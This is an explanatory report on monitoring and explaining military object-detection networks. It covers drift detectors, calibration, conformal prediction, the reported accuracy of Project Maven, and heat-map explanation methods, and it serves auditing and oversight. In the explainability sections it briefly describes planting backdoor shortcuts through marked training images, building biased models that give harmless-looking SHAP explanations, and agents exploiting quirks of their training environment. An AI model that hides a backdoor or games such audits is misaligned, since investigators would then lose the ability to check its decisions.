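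The monitors separated familiar and unfamiliar images only moderately well. A common measure is the chance that a monitor scores a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one, where guessing would give 0.5. The largest-probability method scored 0.724 and the Mahalanobis distance method scored 0.773, the best of six methods. When the threshold was set to classify 95% of one group correctly, both methods misclassified more than 80% of the other group. On a data-centre graphics processor, the Mahalanobis method took 3.7 milliseconds per image and the largest-probability method took 0.25, so checking 10,000 patches would take 37 seconds and 2.5 seconds respectively. A drone's computer would probably take longer.

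Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would have raised most of its alarms on photographs that the network classified correctly. It would have flagged every unfamiliar photograph, and the network still labelled 84% of them correctly.

The meaning of an alarm depends on what the designers chose as familiar. *GEPC* (2026) describes a radar test in which patches of open sea are familiar and patches that contain a ship are not. An alarm in this test signals a detection rather than a fault. But an iceberg or an oil rig could raise the same alarm, and the operator would have to know which kind of monitor was running to interpret the alarm.

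Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem is fundamental. A low maximum probability shows that the model does not clearly favour one of its known classes, which can happen with an ordinary image. The alert that scored 0.61 for "military vehicle" and 0.37 for "tractor" may be a familiar vehicle half hidden by a barn. An object of an unknown kind can also score high if it has the features the model uses to tell its known classes apart. The paper reports tests of 14 networks trained on a large photograph collection, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. Methods using scores based on the logits, including energy, accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

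Distance in feature space has a related weakness, because a network learns only the features that help it tell its classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, whose features fell close to those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated familiar from unfamiliar images with a score of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A tank detector could fail in the same way with a combine harvester if its training didn't require it to learn features that distinguish the two.

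The usual fixes help in some cases. Engineers can add an "anything else" class, but Li and colleagues found that this worked only for objects similar to the examples of that class used in training. Engineers can also train the model to give low confidence on a large set of outside images. This improved detection on most of the tests for unknown classes, but it cut accuracy by more than ten percentage points on familiar objects in altered images, such as noisy ones. That makes it a poor choice for a force that expects smoke and rain. Bigger models trained on more data did better but still made errors. The critique is convincing for unknown kinds of object. It applies less to a failed sensor, because a simple brightness check can catch a nearly black image.

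### How many alarms are real

Even a monitor far better than those in the aerial test raises mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 100 of the 10,000 patches on a mission are unfamiliar, a monitor that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would raise 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar patch | 80 | 20 | 100 |
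| Familiar patch | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms (14%) are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% with no loss of detection. The crew also now gets more alarms about the detector (575) than alerts from it (244), which gives them a reason to ignore the alarms.

If snow makes 1,000 of the patches unfamiliar, the same monitor raises 800 real alarms and 450 false ones, so a single alarm is 64% likely to be real. The total rises from 575 to 1,250, and that increase is better evidence of a problem than any one alarm.

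### When the sensor's settings give the warning

A monitor can sometimes detect unfamiliar inputs without examining the image. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks to name 40 types of civilian vehicle in synthetic aperture radar images, which are built up from radar echoes off the ground. Accuracy depended heavily on the radar's downward viewing angle, averaging 57% when the nearest angle in the training data was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

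Including training images at the test angle for only some vehicle types made the network worse at recognising the rest. In one version, 30 types had training images at the test angle and 10 had them only at an angle 45 degrees away. The network identified the 10 types correctly 9% of the time, compared with 22% when no type had images at the test angle. It misclassified 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30 types. The network had apparently learned to treat the appearance of the viewing angle as a clue to the vehicle type. An operator who saw good results for the 30 types would have had no reason to expect these errors.

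Shaya calls these errors confident but reports no confidence scores, so the experiment does not show whether the kind of monitor described above would have flagged them. It does suggest a simpler monitor that uses the angle the radar always records. Software can compare that angle with the angles in the training images for each candidate vehicle and send the case to an analyst if the difference is large. The same approach works for altitude, zoom and season, provided that the developers documented the training data and the people who field the system receive that documentation.

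### Watching a stream

A statistical test on a batch of images can reveal a shift that is too small to show in any one of them. A two-sample test compares a reference set, usually from the training or test data, with a recent window of images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one measured quantity, such as brightness. For every brightness, it calculates the share of reference images and the share of recent images that are darker, and takes the largest gap between the two shares. With n reference images and m recent ones, the gap would exceed about 1.36 √((n + m)/(nm)) in only 5% of windows if nothing had changed.

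With 1,000 reference images, the gap needed for an alarm shrinks quickly as the window grows.

| Images in the window | Gap needed for an alarm |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.343 |
| 64 | 0.175 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 |

Suppose the largest gap occurs at a brightness below which 30% of the reference images fall. If 10 of 16 recent images also fall below it, the gap is 0.325 and the test raises no alarm. If 40 of 64 do, the gap is the same but the test raises an alarm. Almansour and Tonguz compared windows of 16, 32 and 64 aerial images and found that tests usually detected the shift more often with larger windows. In the case they present in detail, the Cramér–von Mises test had high detection rates even with 16 images, while the Hellinger distance needed many more. The detection rate is the share of shifted windows that raised an alarm, so a test that always raises an alarm would score 100%. The false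 alarm rate therefore matters just as much.

A cumulative-sum chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, suits a slow decline because it adds up small deviations over time. Suppose a detector's mean confidence is normally 0.80. After each batch of images, the monitor calculates how far the batch's mean confidence falls below 0.80, subtracts 0.05 to allow for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total. If the total becomes negative, the monitor resets it to zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 0.5.

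| Batch | Observed mean | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.80 − 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.50, alarm |

If each batch holds 1,000 patches, half the mission is over before the alarm. A lower alarm level would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. The allowance also lets small declines go undetected. If the mean settles at 0.76, each batch adds −0.01, so the total stays at zero however long the decline lasts.

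### Harmless alarms and silent failures

These tests detect changes in the input, which are constant on a battlefield. Shadows lengthen during the afternoon, and thermal images look different after sunset. With a window of 10,000 patches, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm if the share of patches below some brightness rises from 30% to 35%. A passing cloud could cause that without changing any labels.

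Repeated testing causes more false alarms. A mission of 10,000 patches contains 625 windows of 16, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate will raise about 31 false alarms even if nothing has changed. Testing hundreds of features separately makes this much worse unless engineers tighten the threshold for each one. The formula also assumes independent images, but neighbouring video frames show nearly the same scene. Sixty-four consecutive frames of one dark field can therefore look like strong evidence of a shift when they are closer to a single observation.

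But some serious failures leave the statistics almost unchanged. Suppose an enemy repaints all its vehicles and the detector now misses every one. In the running example, this affects the 45 patches out of 10,000 where the detector used to find vehicles. Even if the confidence on each of them falls by 0.3, the mean over the whole mission falls by only 0.001. The number of alerts drops from 244 to about 200, but a flight over an area with no vehicles would produce the same drop.

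Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average. If snow lowers confidence to 0.65 on half the patches and raises it to 0.95 on the other half, the mean is still 0.80. A cumulative-sum chart would not detect this change, but a two-sample test on the full distribution of scores would.

The hardest change to detect is one in the military significance of what the images show. If a militia begins to carry ammunition in ordinary farm tractors, photographs of the tractors look the same as before, so no statistic that a monitor computes from them can reveal the change. Analysts have to learn of it from another source.

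### What a confidence of 90% should mean

A detector is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated detector gives 100 alerts a confidence of 0.90, about 90 of them are correct. Analysts need calibration to weigh a score against other intelligence, but a high score can be badly calibrated even when the software has no fault.

Suppose engineers calibrated the vehicle detector on test images in which one patch in ten contained a vehicle, but in the field only one in 200 does. The 244 alerts might then divide as follows.

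| Stated confidence | Mean | Alerts | Correct | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.70 | 132 | 13 | 10% |
| 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.90 | 112 | 32 | 29% |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between mean confidence and actual frequency in each group, weighted by the number of cases. A perfect score is 0, and the score here is (132/244) × |0.70 − 0.10| + (112/244) × |0.90 − 0.29|, or about 0.61.

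The fall from 90% to 29% occurs only because vehicles are rarer in the field than in the test. A probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. The odds that a random patch contained a vehicle were 1 to 9 in the test but are about 22 times lower in the field, at 1 to 199. Dividing 9 by 22 gives odds of about 0.41 to 1, or 29%. If a force knows roughly how common vehicles are in an area, its engineers can make this correction without new labelled images. The correction assumes that vehicles and empty fields look the same as in the test, so it does not help with snow or a new camera.

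Engineers often correct general overconfidence by dividing all the logits by a fixed temperature, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled examples. This leaves the order of the classes unchanged, and the corrected scores are reliable only to the extent that those examples resemble the inputs met in the field.

In an Air Force test, an experimental target recogniser's confidence far exceeded its accuracy. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) reports that developers had fed it data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, said it was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its confidence indicated a 90% success rate.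 Such overconfidence makes an operator more likely to accept a wrong label. Simpson gave these figures in spoken remarks, and the article does not give the number of images.

### Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Vladimir Vovk and other mathematicians developed it from the late 1990s. The split version works with any trained classifier and needs only labelled cases that were not used in training.

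Suppose there are 99 such calibration cases and the target is an error rate of at most 10%.

1. For each case, the engineers calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the model did badly on that case.
2. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. The position comes from multiplying 99 + 1 by 0.9. Suppose this score is 0.65.
3. For a new image, the software lists every label with a score of 0.65 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.35.

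The alert with probabilities of 0.61 for "military vehicle", 0.37 for "tractor" and 0.02 for "other" now produces the set {military vehicle, tractor}. This set is more useful to an analyst than the word "vehicle" because it includes the alternative that someone has to rule out.

The guarantee depends on how the scores rank. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any position from 1st to 100th in the combined list. The set includes the correct label whenever that score is in the first 90 positions, which happens with a probability of at least 90%. This holds however good or bad the model is, though a bad model produces larger sets.

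However, the 90% is an average over all image patches, most of which show empty fields. Only 50 of the 10,000 patches show vehicles, so the sets could omit the correct label for every vehicle and still have an error rate of 0.5%. To avoid this, engineers can calibrate each class separately, using 99 vehicle images to set the threshold for "military vehicle". These images are hard to collect if the vehicle is new or rare.

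The argument about ranks no longer holds when the data distribution shifts. Suppose the engineers calibrated in summer and snow now raises every correct label's score by 0.20. With a cutoff of 0.65, the correct label enters the set only if its summer score would have been 0.45 or less. If 70% of the summer scores were that low, the sets contain the correct label about 70% of the time, while the display still shows 90%. Extended versions of the method can adjust for a shift, but they need either an estimate of how the new data differ from the old or a steady supply of correct labels from the field.

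### Estimating accuracy without labels

Commanders would rather know the detector's current accuracy than receive an alarm that something has changed. If the detector is calibrated, its mean confidence estimates its accuracy. A refinement sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled test patches above it equals the detector's accuracy on them. For example, if the detector was right on 900 of 1,000 test patches, and 900 of the 1,000 had a confidence above 0.70, the threshold is 0.70. If only 760 of 1,000 patches in the field exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 76%.

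Both estimates assume that confidence falls when accuracy does. For the Air Force recogniser, mean confidence would have given an estimated accuracy of about 90%, when the true figure was about 25%. Another approach runs two different models and treats frequent disagreement as a sign of error, but it can miss errors when the models share a weakness. In Shaya's study, a network pretrained on photographs and one pretrained on radar images both relied heavily on the ground around the vehicle. On unfamiliar ground, their accuracy fell to 23% and 17%.

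No method can work in every case, as the example of farm tractors carrying ammunition shows. The same unlabelled images are consistent with two different sets of correct labels, and any formula that uses only the images must give the same estimate for both. Each method therefore depends on an assumption about what kind of change has occurred.

Even a few verified answers can be more informative. If analysts check 100 randomly chosen alerts and find 18 correct, the true share is probably between about 10% and 26%. That range is wide, but it would have been enough to show that a detector's reported 90% was far too high. The alerts have to be chosen at random, because checking only those that led to strikes would mostly measure the judgement of the people who approved the strikes. Finding missed vehicles also requires a sample of the patches that raised no alert.

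### The early Maven figures

The most widely repeated accuracy figures for military object detection come from Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Its models now feed the Maven Smart System, the US military's data-fusion and targeting software, built by Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, distinguishes this platform from the automated target recognition that supplies it with labels. The accuracy figures apply only to the recognition models.

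According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and fell below 30% in adverse conditions. The outlet attributes the figure below 30% to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven in live-fire exercises.

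Later accounts disagree about the details. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) applies the 60% and 84% figures to tanks, says they come from early testing and gives 30% for snowfall. The Brennan Center also refers to tanks, with about 60% in good weather and 30% in snow. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* attributes the drop below 30% to desert terrain such as western Iraq, citing US officials who spoke to Bloomberg. This is hard to reconcile with the Bloomberg summary, which reports that the training data emphasised deserts and that accuracy fell elsewhere.

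None of these accounts defines "correctly identified". If it means the share of tanks that the software found, Maven would find 30 out of 50 tanks, the analysts 42, and Maven in snow 15. If it means the share of labels that were right, the figures don't show how many tanks were missed. The two measures can differ greatly. The example detector finds 90% of vehicles, but only 18% of its alerts are correct.

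The figures are dated, since they describe models from 2024 or earlier. Performance was poor at first. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the first software useless and disconnected it. Its detections later helped at times, but more than half were still wrong. Manson said in an interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), that the models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. The Americans gathered more satellite images and pressed contractors to retrain the algorithms overnight. The models then began to find tanks in the long column heading for Kyiv.

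The snow was obvious without a statistical test. The unit lacked a measurement of accuracy in those conditions and a model that worked in them, and both required labelled images. A monitor is more useful when the change is hard for people to see, such as a small shift in a camera's focus. CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it gives no newer detection rate to show how the models perform in snow today.

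Moving the models to other equipment was a separate problem. Manson said in the same interview that target recognition on board drones had not succeeded. Developers adapted Maven algorithms using large amounts of data on Chinese vessels, and the software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. She attributed the disappointing results partly to algorithms arriving late and to the difficulty of fitting them to many kinds of drone.

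### When someone causes the shift on purpose

An enemy, unlike the weather, can adapt to an out-of-distribution monitor by making images look more familiar. Camouflage makes a vehicle resemble its surroundings, so that part of the image looks like an ordinary empty field. A decoy resembles a real target, so its features fall near the centre of the "tank" cluster. In both cases, the monitor is less likely to raise an alarm than it would be for a harmless change of season.

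Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are all camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's estimate from the front, with no published test to support it. He considered the technology effective in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. His company leaves the decision to strike to an operator.

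An enemy can also exploit a network's reliance on the background. Shaya trained networks on radar images of vehicles in two simple landscapes and tested them on images from three cluttered ones. The networks identified 96.8% of the vehicles correctly in the simple landscapes, but only 22.8% in the cluttered ones. Blanking out everything except a square around the vehicle raised accuracy in the cluttered landscapes to 30.8%, so the surroundings had contributed to the errors. An enemy who knew nothing about the software could cause part of this loss by parking vehicles in front of a factory instead of on bare soil.

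Engineers can find this weakness before deployment by blanking out the vehicle instead. On MSTAR, the standard public test set of ten military vehicles, Shaya's network still chose the correct vehicle 73.3% of the time when the centre of each image was missing, compared with 10% for guessing. The usual accuracy score on that set, about 99%, does not reveal the problem.

Comparing sensors that measure different physical properties offers some protection against false inputs. A decoy may look right to a camera but lack the heat of a running engine, and a navigation signal that shows a drone moving five kilometres in one second contradicts its speedometer. Such checks do not depend on whether the false input resembles the training data. They fail if the enemy deceives both sensors or if both lose their signal. They can also raise false alarms, since a real tank that has stood overnight with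 its engine off may be as cold as a decoy.

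## Why a log is not an explanation, and how single decisions are explained

A monitor can warn that a detector has become unreliable, and a log can record what the detector did, but neither shows why it assigned a particular label. Two detectors can assign the same labels for different reasons and produce identical logs.

Suppose detector A responds to the outline of a military truck, and detector B responds to the deep tyre tracks such trucks leave in soft ground. In every image the detectors have processed so far, the truck and the tracks have appeared together or not at all.

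| Image | Military outline | Tracks | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military truck in a muddy field (logged) | Yes | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Empty field (logged) | No | No | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Civilian truck parked beside old tracks (not yet seen) | No | Yes | 0.05 | 0.95 |

An investigator who has only the first two kinds of image cannot tell which detector produced a log, no matter how many entries of the same kind it holds or how accurate their times and version numbers are.

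The investigator can settle the question by painting over the tracks in a logged image of a military truck and running both detectors again. Detector A still gives 0.95, while detector B's score drops to 0.05. No record of past outputs contains this result, because neither detector had received an image of the truck without its tracks.

An investigator can test whether the tracks affected the decision by changing only the tracks in a copy of one image. The log might happen to include a civilian truck parked beside tracks, but real scenes differ in many ways at once. The investigator could not be sure whether the tracks, the colour of the mud or the low winter sun had made the difference.

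Even if a log recorded every internal value of the model, experiments would still be necessary. The values are unlabelled, so to learn which ones respond to tracks, someone has to compare the values with and without tracks present.

### Three meanings of "why"

Masking the tracks shows which features of the image affected the score. Someone who asks why the software labelled the truck may instead want to know whether the label was justified. The tracks are a clear cause of Detector B's score, but they are weak evidence for the label "military truck" in a field where farmers drive heavy tractors.

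A lawyer asks whether the people who approved the strike had enough reason, given what they knew and could have checked, to treat the object as a military target. A commander who acted on an alert from detector B may have acted lawfully if they confirmed the truck through a second source. Even if an alert from detector A was sound, a commander who ignored a report of children nearby may have acted unlawfully.

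People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, warns that soldiers who have seen a system perform well may come to treat its explanations as justifications for its targeting decisions, and then miss a flawed one. The usual definition of an explanation adds to the risk. *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019), a survey of AI for US defence and intelligence problems, describes explainable AI as giving reasons that a human can understand, even if they do not fully describe how the system reached its recommendation. An investigator also needs the explanation to match the model's behaviour, because an understandable but inaccurate one misdirects the inquiry.

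### Covering parts of the image

The simplest explanation method, occlusion, repeats the masking experiment across the whole image. An engineer divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches, covers one patch with grey, runs the model and notes how far the score falls. After doing this for every patch, the engineer colours each one by its fall in score to produce a heat map. The heat map is an attribution, an explanation that shows how much each input feature contributed to an output.

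Occlusion can miss redundant features. If detector B needs only one wheel track and the image shows two, covering either one leaves the score at 0.95, so the heat map marks neither track as important even though the tracks caused the alert.

Two other methods hide many parts of the image at once. RISE runs the model on thousands of copies of the image with random areas hidden, and scores each pixel by how high the output was when that pixel was visible. LIME hides random groups of neighbouring pixels and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores, and the weights are the explanation. Because LIME draws its samples at random, it can give a different explanation of the same decision each time. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) lists this among the obstacles to using LIME in audits. An investigator can save the random seed to reproduce one explanation, but should also repeat the procedure with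 other seeds to see whether the explanation changes.

### Following the gradient

Gradient methods calculate how quickly the score changes as a single pixel gets slightly brighter. The simplest map shows the size of this rate for each pixel, |∂F/∂x|, where F is the score and x is the pixel's value. One backward pass through the network gives the rate for every pixel, so the method is much faster than occlusion.

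However, a feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. Suppose the score equals the engine's heat up to a heat of 1 and then stays at 1. For an engine with a heat of 2, slightly more or less heat changes nothing. Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image x′ to the real image x:

credit = (x − x′) × average of ∂F/∂x along the path

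With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. The credit is (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole rise in the score. The credits for all pixels add up to the difference between the scores for the real image and the baseline. The credits depend on the choice of baseline. If it is a black image, black pixels get no credit, even when the model recognised a vehicle by its dark windows.

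Grad-CAM applies the same idea deeper in the network, where each layer contains a set of coarse maps that respond to different patterns. It weights each map by its average gradient, adds the maps together and discards negative values. In many networks the final maps have 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of the original picture. A small vehicle and the tracks beside it can fall within the same cell, in which case the result cannot show which of them influenced the decision.

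### Dividing the credit

When features work together, the credit for each one depends on the order in which they arrive. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, solved the same problem in 1953 for players who share the winnings of a game. His method averages a feature's contribution over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the credit for feature i, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

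Suppose a detector gives 0.1 with neither heat nor shape, 0.3 with heat alone, 0.4 with shape alone and 0.9 with both.

| Order | Added by heat | Added by shape |
|---|---|---|
| Heat first | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Shape first | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The credits add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The method also works for the two wheel tracks, where occlusion failed. If the output is 0.1 with no track and 0.9 with one or both, each track gets a credit of 0.4.

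Shapley values still don't show whether an alert depended on a particular track. Suppose another detector outputs 0.1 with neither track, 0.5 with one and 0.9 with both. Each track again gets a Shapley value of 0.4. But if the alert threshold is 0.60, erasing one track cancels the alert in this detector and changes nothing in the first. An investigator who needs to know this has to test it directly.

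Exact calculation soon becomes impossible, because 196 patches can be present or absent in about 10⁵⁹ combinations. Software such as SHAP therefore estimates the values, often from a sample of combinations. It also has to replace absent patches with something, for instance a grey patch or a patch from another image. Pathak cites work in which researchers built biased models for which SHAP produced harmless-looking explanations. This is possible because a model can respond differently to the artificial inputs that such tools create. It matters if the supplier of the model under investigation also provides the explanation tool.

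### The smallest change and the most similar case

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output, preferably the smallest one. Suppose a detector scores a vehicle at 0.70, and for similar images the score rises by 0.02 for each degree of engine temperature and by 0.05 for each metre of visible length. The score would have fallen to the threshold of 0.60 if the engine had been 5 degrees cooler, or if a wall had hidden another 2 metres of the vehicle. Both explanations are true, and to say which change is smaller, someone must decide how many degrees are equal to a metre.

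With images, the smallest change that would alter the model's decision is often useless as an explanation. Changing a few pixels, invisibly to a person, may be enough to switch the label from tank to tractor. Engineers therefore restrict the search to changes that could occur in the world, such as a cooler engine or a missing trailer. Pathak points out that counterfactuals were meant to help the people a decision affects without revealing the model's logic. They therefore suit a supplier with trade secrets better than an auditor who needs to examine that logic.

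Example-based methods show the user training images that resemble the case. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Turek, 2021) describes a project in which Rutgers University and GE Healthcare selected example scans to teach radiologists how an algorithm diagnosed collapsed lungs. In a user study, the radiologists predicted the algorithm's answer more successfully than they predicted the patient's condition, so they had learned something about the algorithm itself, including its mistakes.

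The method would fail to separate the two truck detectors. If every training image of a military truck also shows tracks, the most similar examples for both detectors will contain a truck and its tracks.

### Looking for concepts inside the network

A heat map can highlight the mud beside a truck without showing whether the network responded to the mud's tracks, colour or texture. Concept methods try to identify such features. An engineer runs images with and without tracks through the network and records the internal values at one layer. The engineer then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to use those values to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new images, the layer contains information about tracks.

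The network may not use that information. Detector A could register tracks internally and still base its score on the truck's outline. To check, the engineer has to remove the concept and rerun the rest of the network. If h is the list of internal values and w is the vector of length 1 that represents tracks, the altered list is h′ = h − (h·w)w.

Suppose h is (3, 4) and tracks correspond to the direction (0, 1), so the altered list is (3, 0). If a detector's score is 0.2 times the first number, it stays at 0.6. If a second detector's score is 0.2 times the second number, it falls from 0.8 to 0, which shows that this detector relied on tracks and the first did not.

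The probe's training images must also include some in which tracks and trucks do not appear together. Otherwise, the direction labelled "tracks" may represent trucks, and the experiment will then give a numerically precise but wrong answer.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

For most networks nobody knows in advance what really drove an output, so researchers have to test the faithfulness of an explanation indirectly.

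A deletion test removes the patches a heat map ranks highest, one at a time, and tracks the score. If the map is faithful, the score should fall early. Suppose an image has three patches and two maps rank them differently.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average height of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Map 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

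The average height of the curve is the area under it divided by its width, and a lower average height is better. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a higher average height is better.

Both tests share a weakness with occlusion. A picture with black squares is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may collapse because of the squares themselves. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured this effect on a network that classifies breast scans. With patches covered in black, six explanation methods had average deletion scores between 0.346 and 0.358, while a random ranking of patches scored 0.355. With patches removed from the network's internal calculation instead, the two best methods scored 0.336 and the random ranking scored 0.512, so the black patches had hidden a real difference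 between those methods and a random ranking. The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to better networks, but the problem with black patches does not depend on the network's accuracy.

A randomised-model check tests whether a heat map depends on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained parameters with random numbers. A faithful map should have changed completely, but some popular methods produced much the same map as before, tracing edges in the photograph. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. The check is a minimum standard, since a map can change with the parameters and still mark the wrong area.

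Planting a shortcut in a network gives engineers the closest thing to a known right answer for testing an explanation method. They might add a small yellow square to every training image of a tank, so that the network learns to identify tanks by the square. They confirm this by adding the square to images of empty fields and seeing whether the network reports a tank, then check whether the explanation method finds the shortcut. An attacker can also plant a shortcut by slipping marked images into the training data. Turek reported that, as of September 2020, a person with an explanation tool was better at finding such sabotage than automated systems working alone. The tool also showed that patterns other than the attacker's exact mark could trigger the same fault.

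### What recent tests found

An explanation method that works on one network may work badly on another. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) applied 13 methods to eight image networks, using the same 1,000 photographs. They compared how the methods ranked on different networks. The average correlation between rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. A force that replaces its detector with a newer type therefore cannot assume that the old explanation method is still the best.

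The benchmark also showed that a common test overstates how accurately heat maps locate objects. The test checks whether the brightest point of the map lies inside a box around the object. Grad-CAM achieved a perfect score of 1.00 on three networks, but the boxes were so large that a random point landed inside one about 60% of the time. When scored by the share of the map's weight that fell within the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM reached only 0.51 to 0.60 on those networks. No method tested this way scored above 0.60 on any network, while a random map scored 0.18.

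A faithful map can score badly on such tests. For detector B, it would put its weight on the tracks, which lie outside the truck's outline. A method that always highlighted the truck would score well and hide the fault. In Shaya's radar experiments, a network identified most vehicles correctly after the vehicle itself had been blanked out, so a faithful map would have had to highlight the surroundings.

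Some maps pass location tests even though their numbers are meaningless. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) examined relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through a network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. The shares should add up to the score. On several newer types of network, existing versions gave shares that collapsed to zero or grew several times too large, yet the maps still marked the right object. The paper proposes rules that keep the sum correct, but many different divisions have the same total, so someone still has to check the shares by experiment.

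Newer methods score better on deletion tests. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed 196 patches one at a time, once starting from the most important and once from the least important, and took the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves. On a large photograph collection, its own method, BiCAM, scored 0.382, compared with 0.269 for attention rollout, an older method that follows how a network passes information between patches. But the test replaced each removed patch with zeros, and the breast-scan study gives reason to repeat it with another kind of mask.

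In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues found a problem with concept methods similar to the one that caused surprise in 2018. They applied sparse autoencoders, programs that search a network's internal values for recurring patterns that people can name, to language models whose parameters were random numbers. Automated scoring rated the patterns about as interpretable as those from trained models. A pattern with a convincing name may therefore reflect nothing that the model has learned.

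None of these studies used military images, but they give an investigator good reason to try several methods and to treat each heat map as a hypothesis. If the map highlights the tracks, the next step is to edit them out of the image realistically, for example by filling the area with undisturbed soil from the same field, and see whether the alert disappears.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

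Much of this research grew out of a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed the questions users should be able to get answered, such as "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and "When do you fail?" The programme covered analysts who receive recommendations from software and operators who direct autonomous systems.

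*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the program's aim as creating systems that users could understand and "appropriately trust". Some of the program's teams altered deep networks to learn features that were easier to explain, others built models with a readable structure, and a third group experimented on finished models from outside, as LIME does.

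Explanation techniques sometimes improved the models. Turek reported on guided zoom, which compares the evidence behind a classification with the evidence the network relied on in training, and corrects the answer if the two do not match. It raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9% in distinguishing similar aircraft, and from 82.3% to 85.0% in distinguishing birds.

The programme was also unusual because it tested explanations on people, about 12,700 by Turek's count. Participants preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough. Such tests are rare elsewhere, according to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025).

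Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), one of the teams, concluded more soberly that explanations have to be highly tailored to the situation, and that many agents that seemed to perform well were brittle. An agent that succeeds by exploiting a quirk of its training environment may have no reason for its actions that a user would recognise. The programme produced many useful tools, but no general method for finding the true reason for a decision by any trained network.

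### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should not depend on explanations added afterwards. Such an explanation is often a second, simpler model that approximates the original. If it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Rudin also showed how little a heat map can convey. In her example, retold by Wood, a map marking the evidence that a picture showed a Siberian husky was almost the same as one marking the evidence that it showed a flute.

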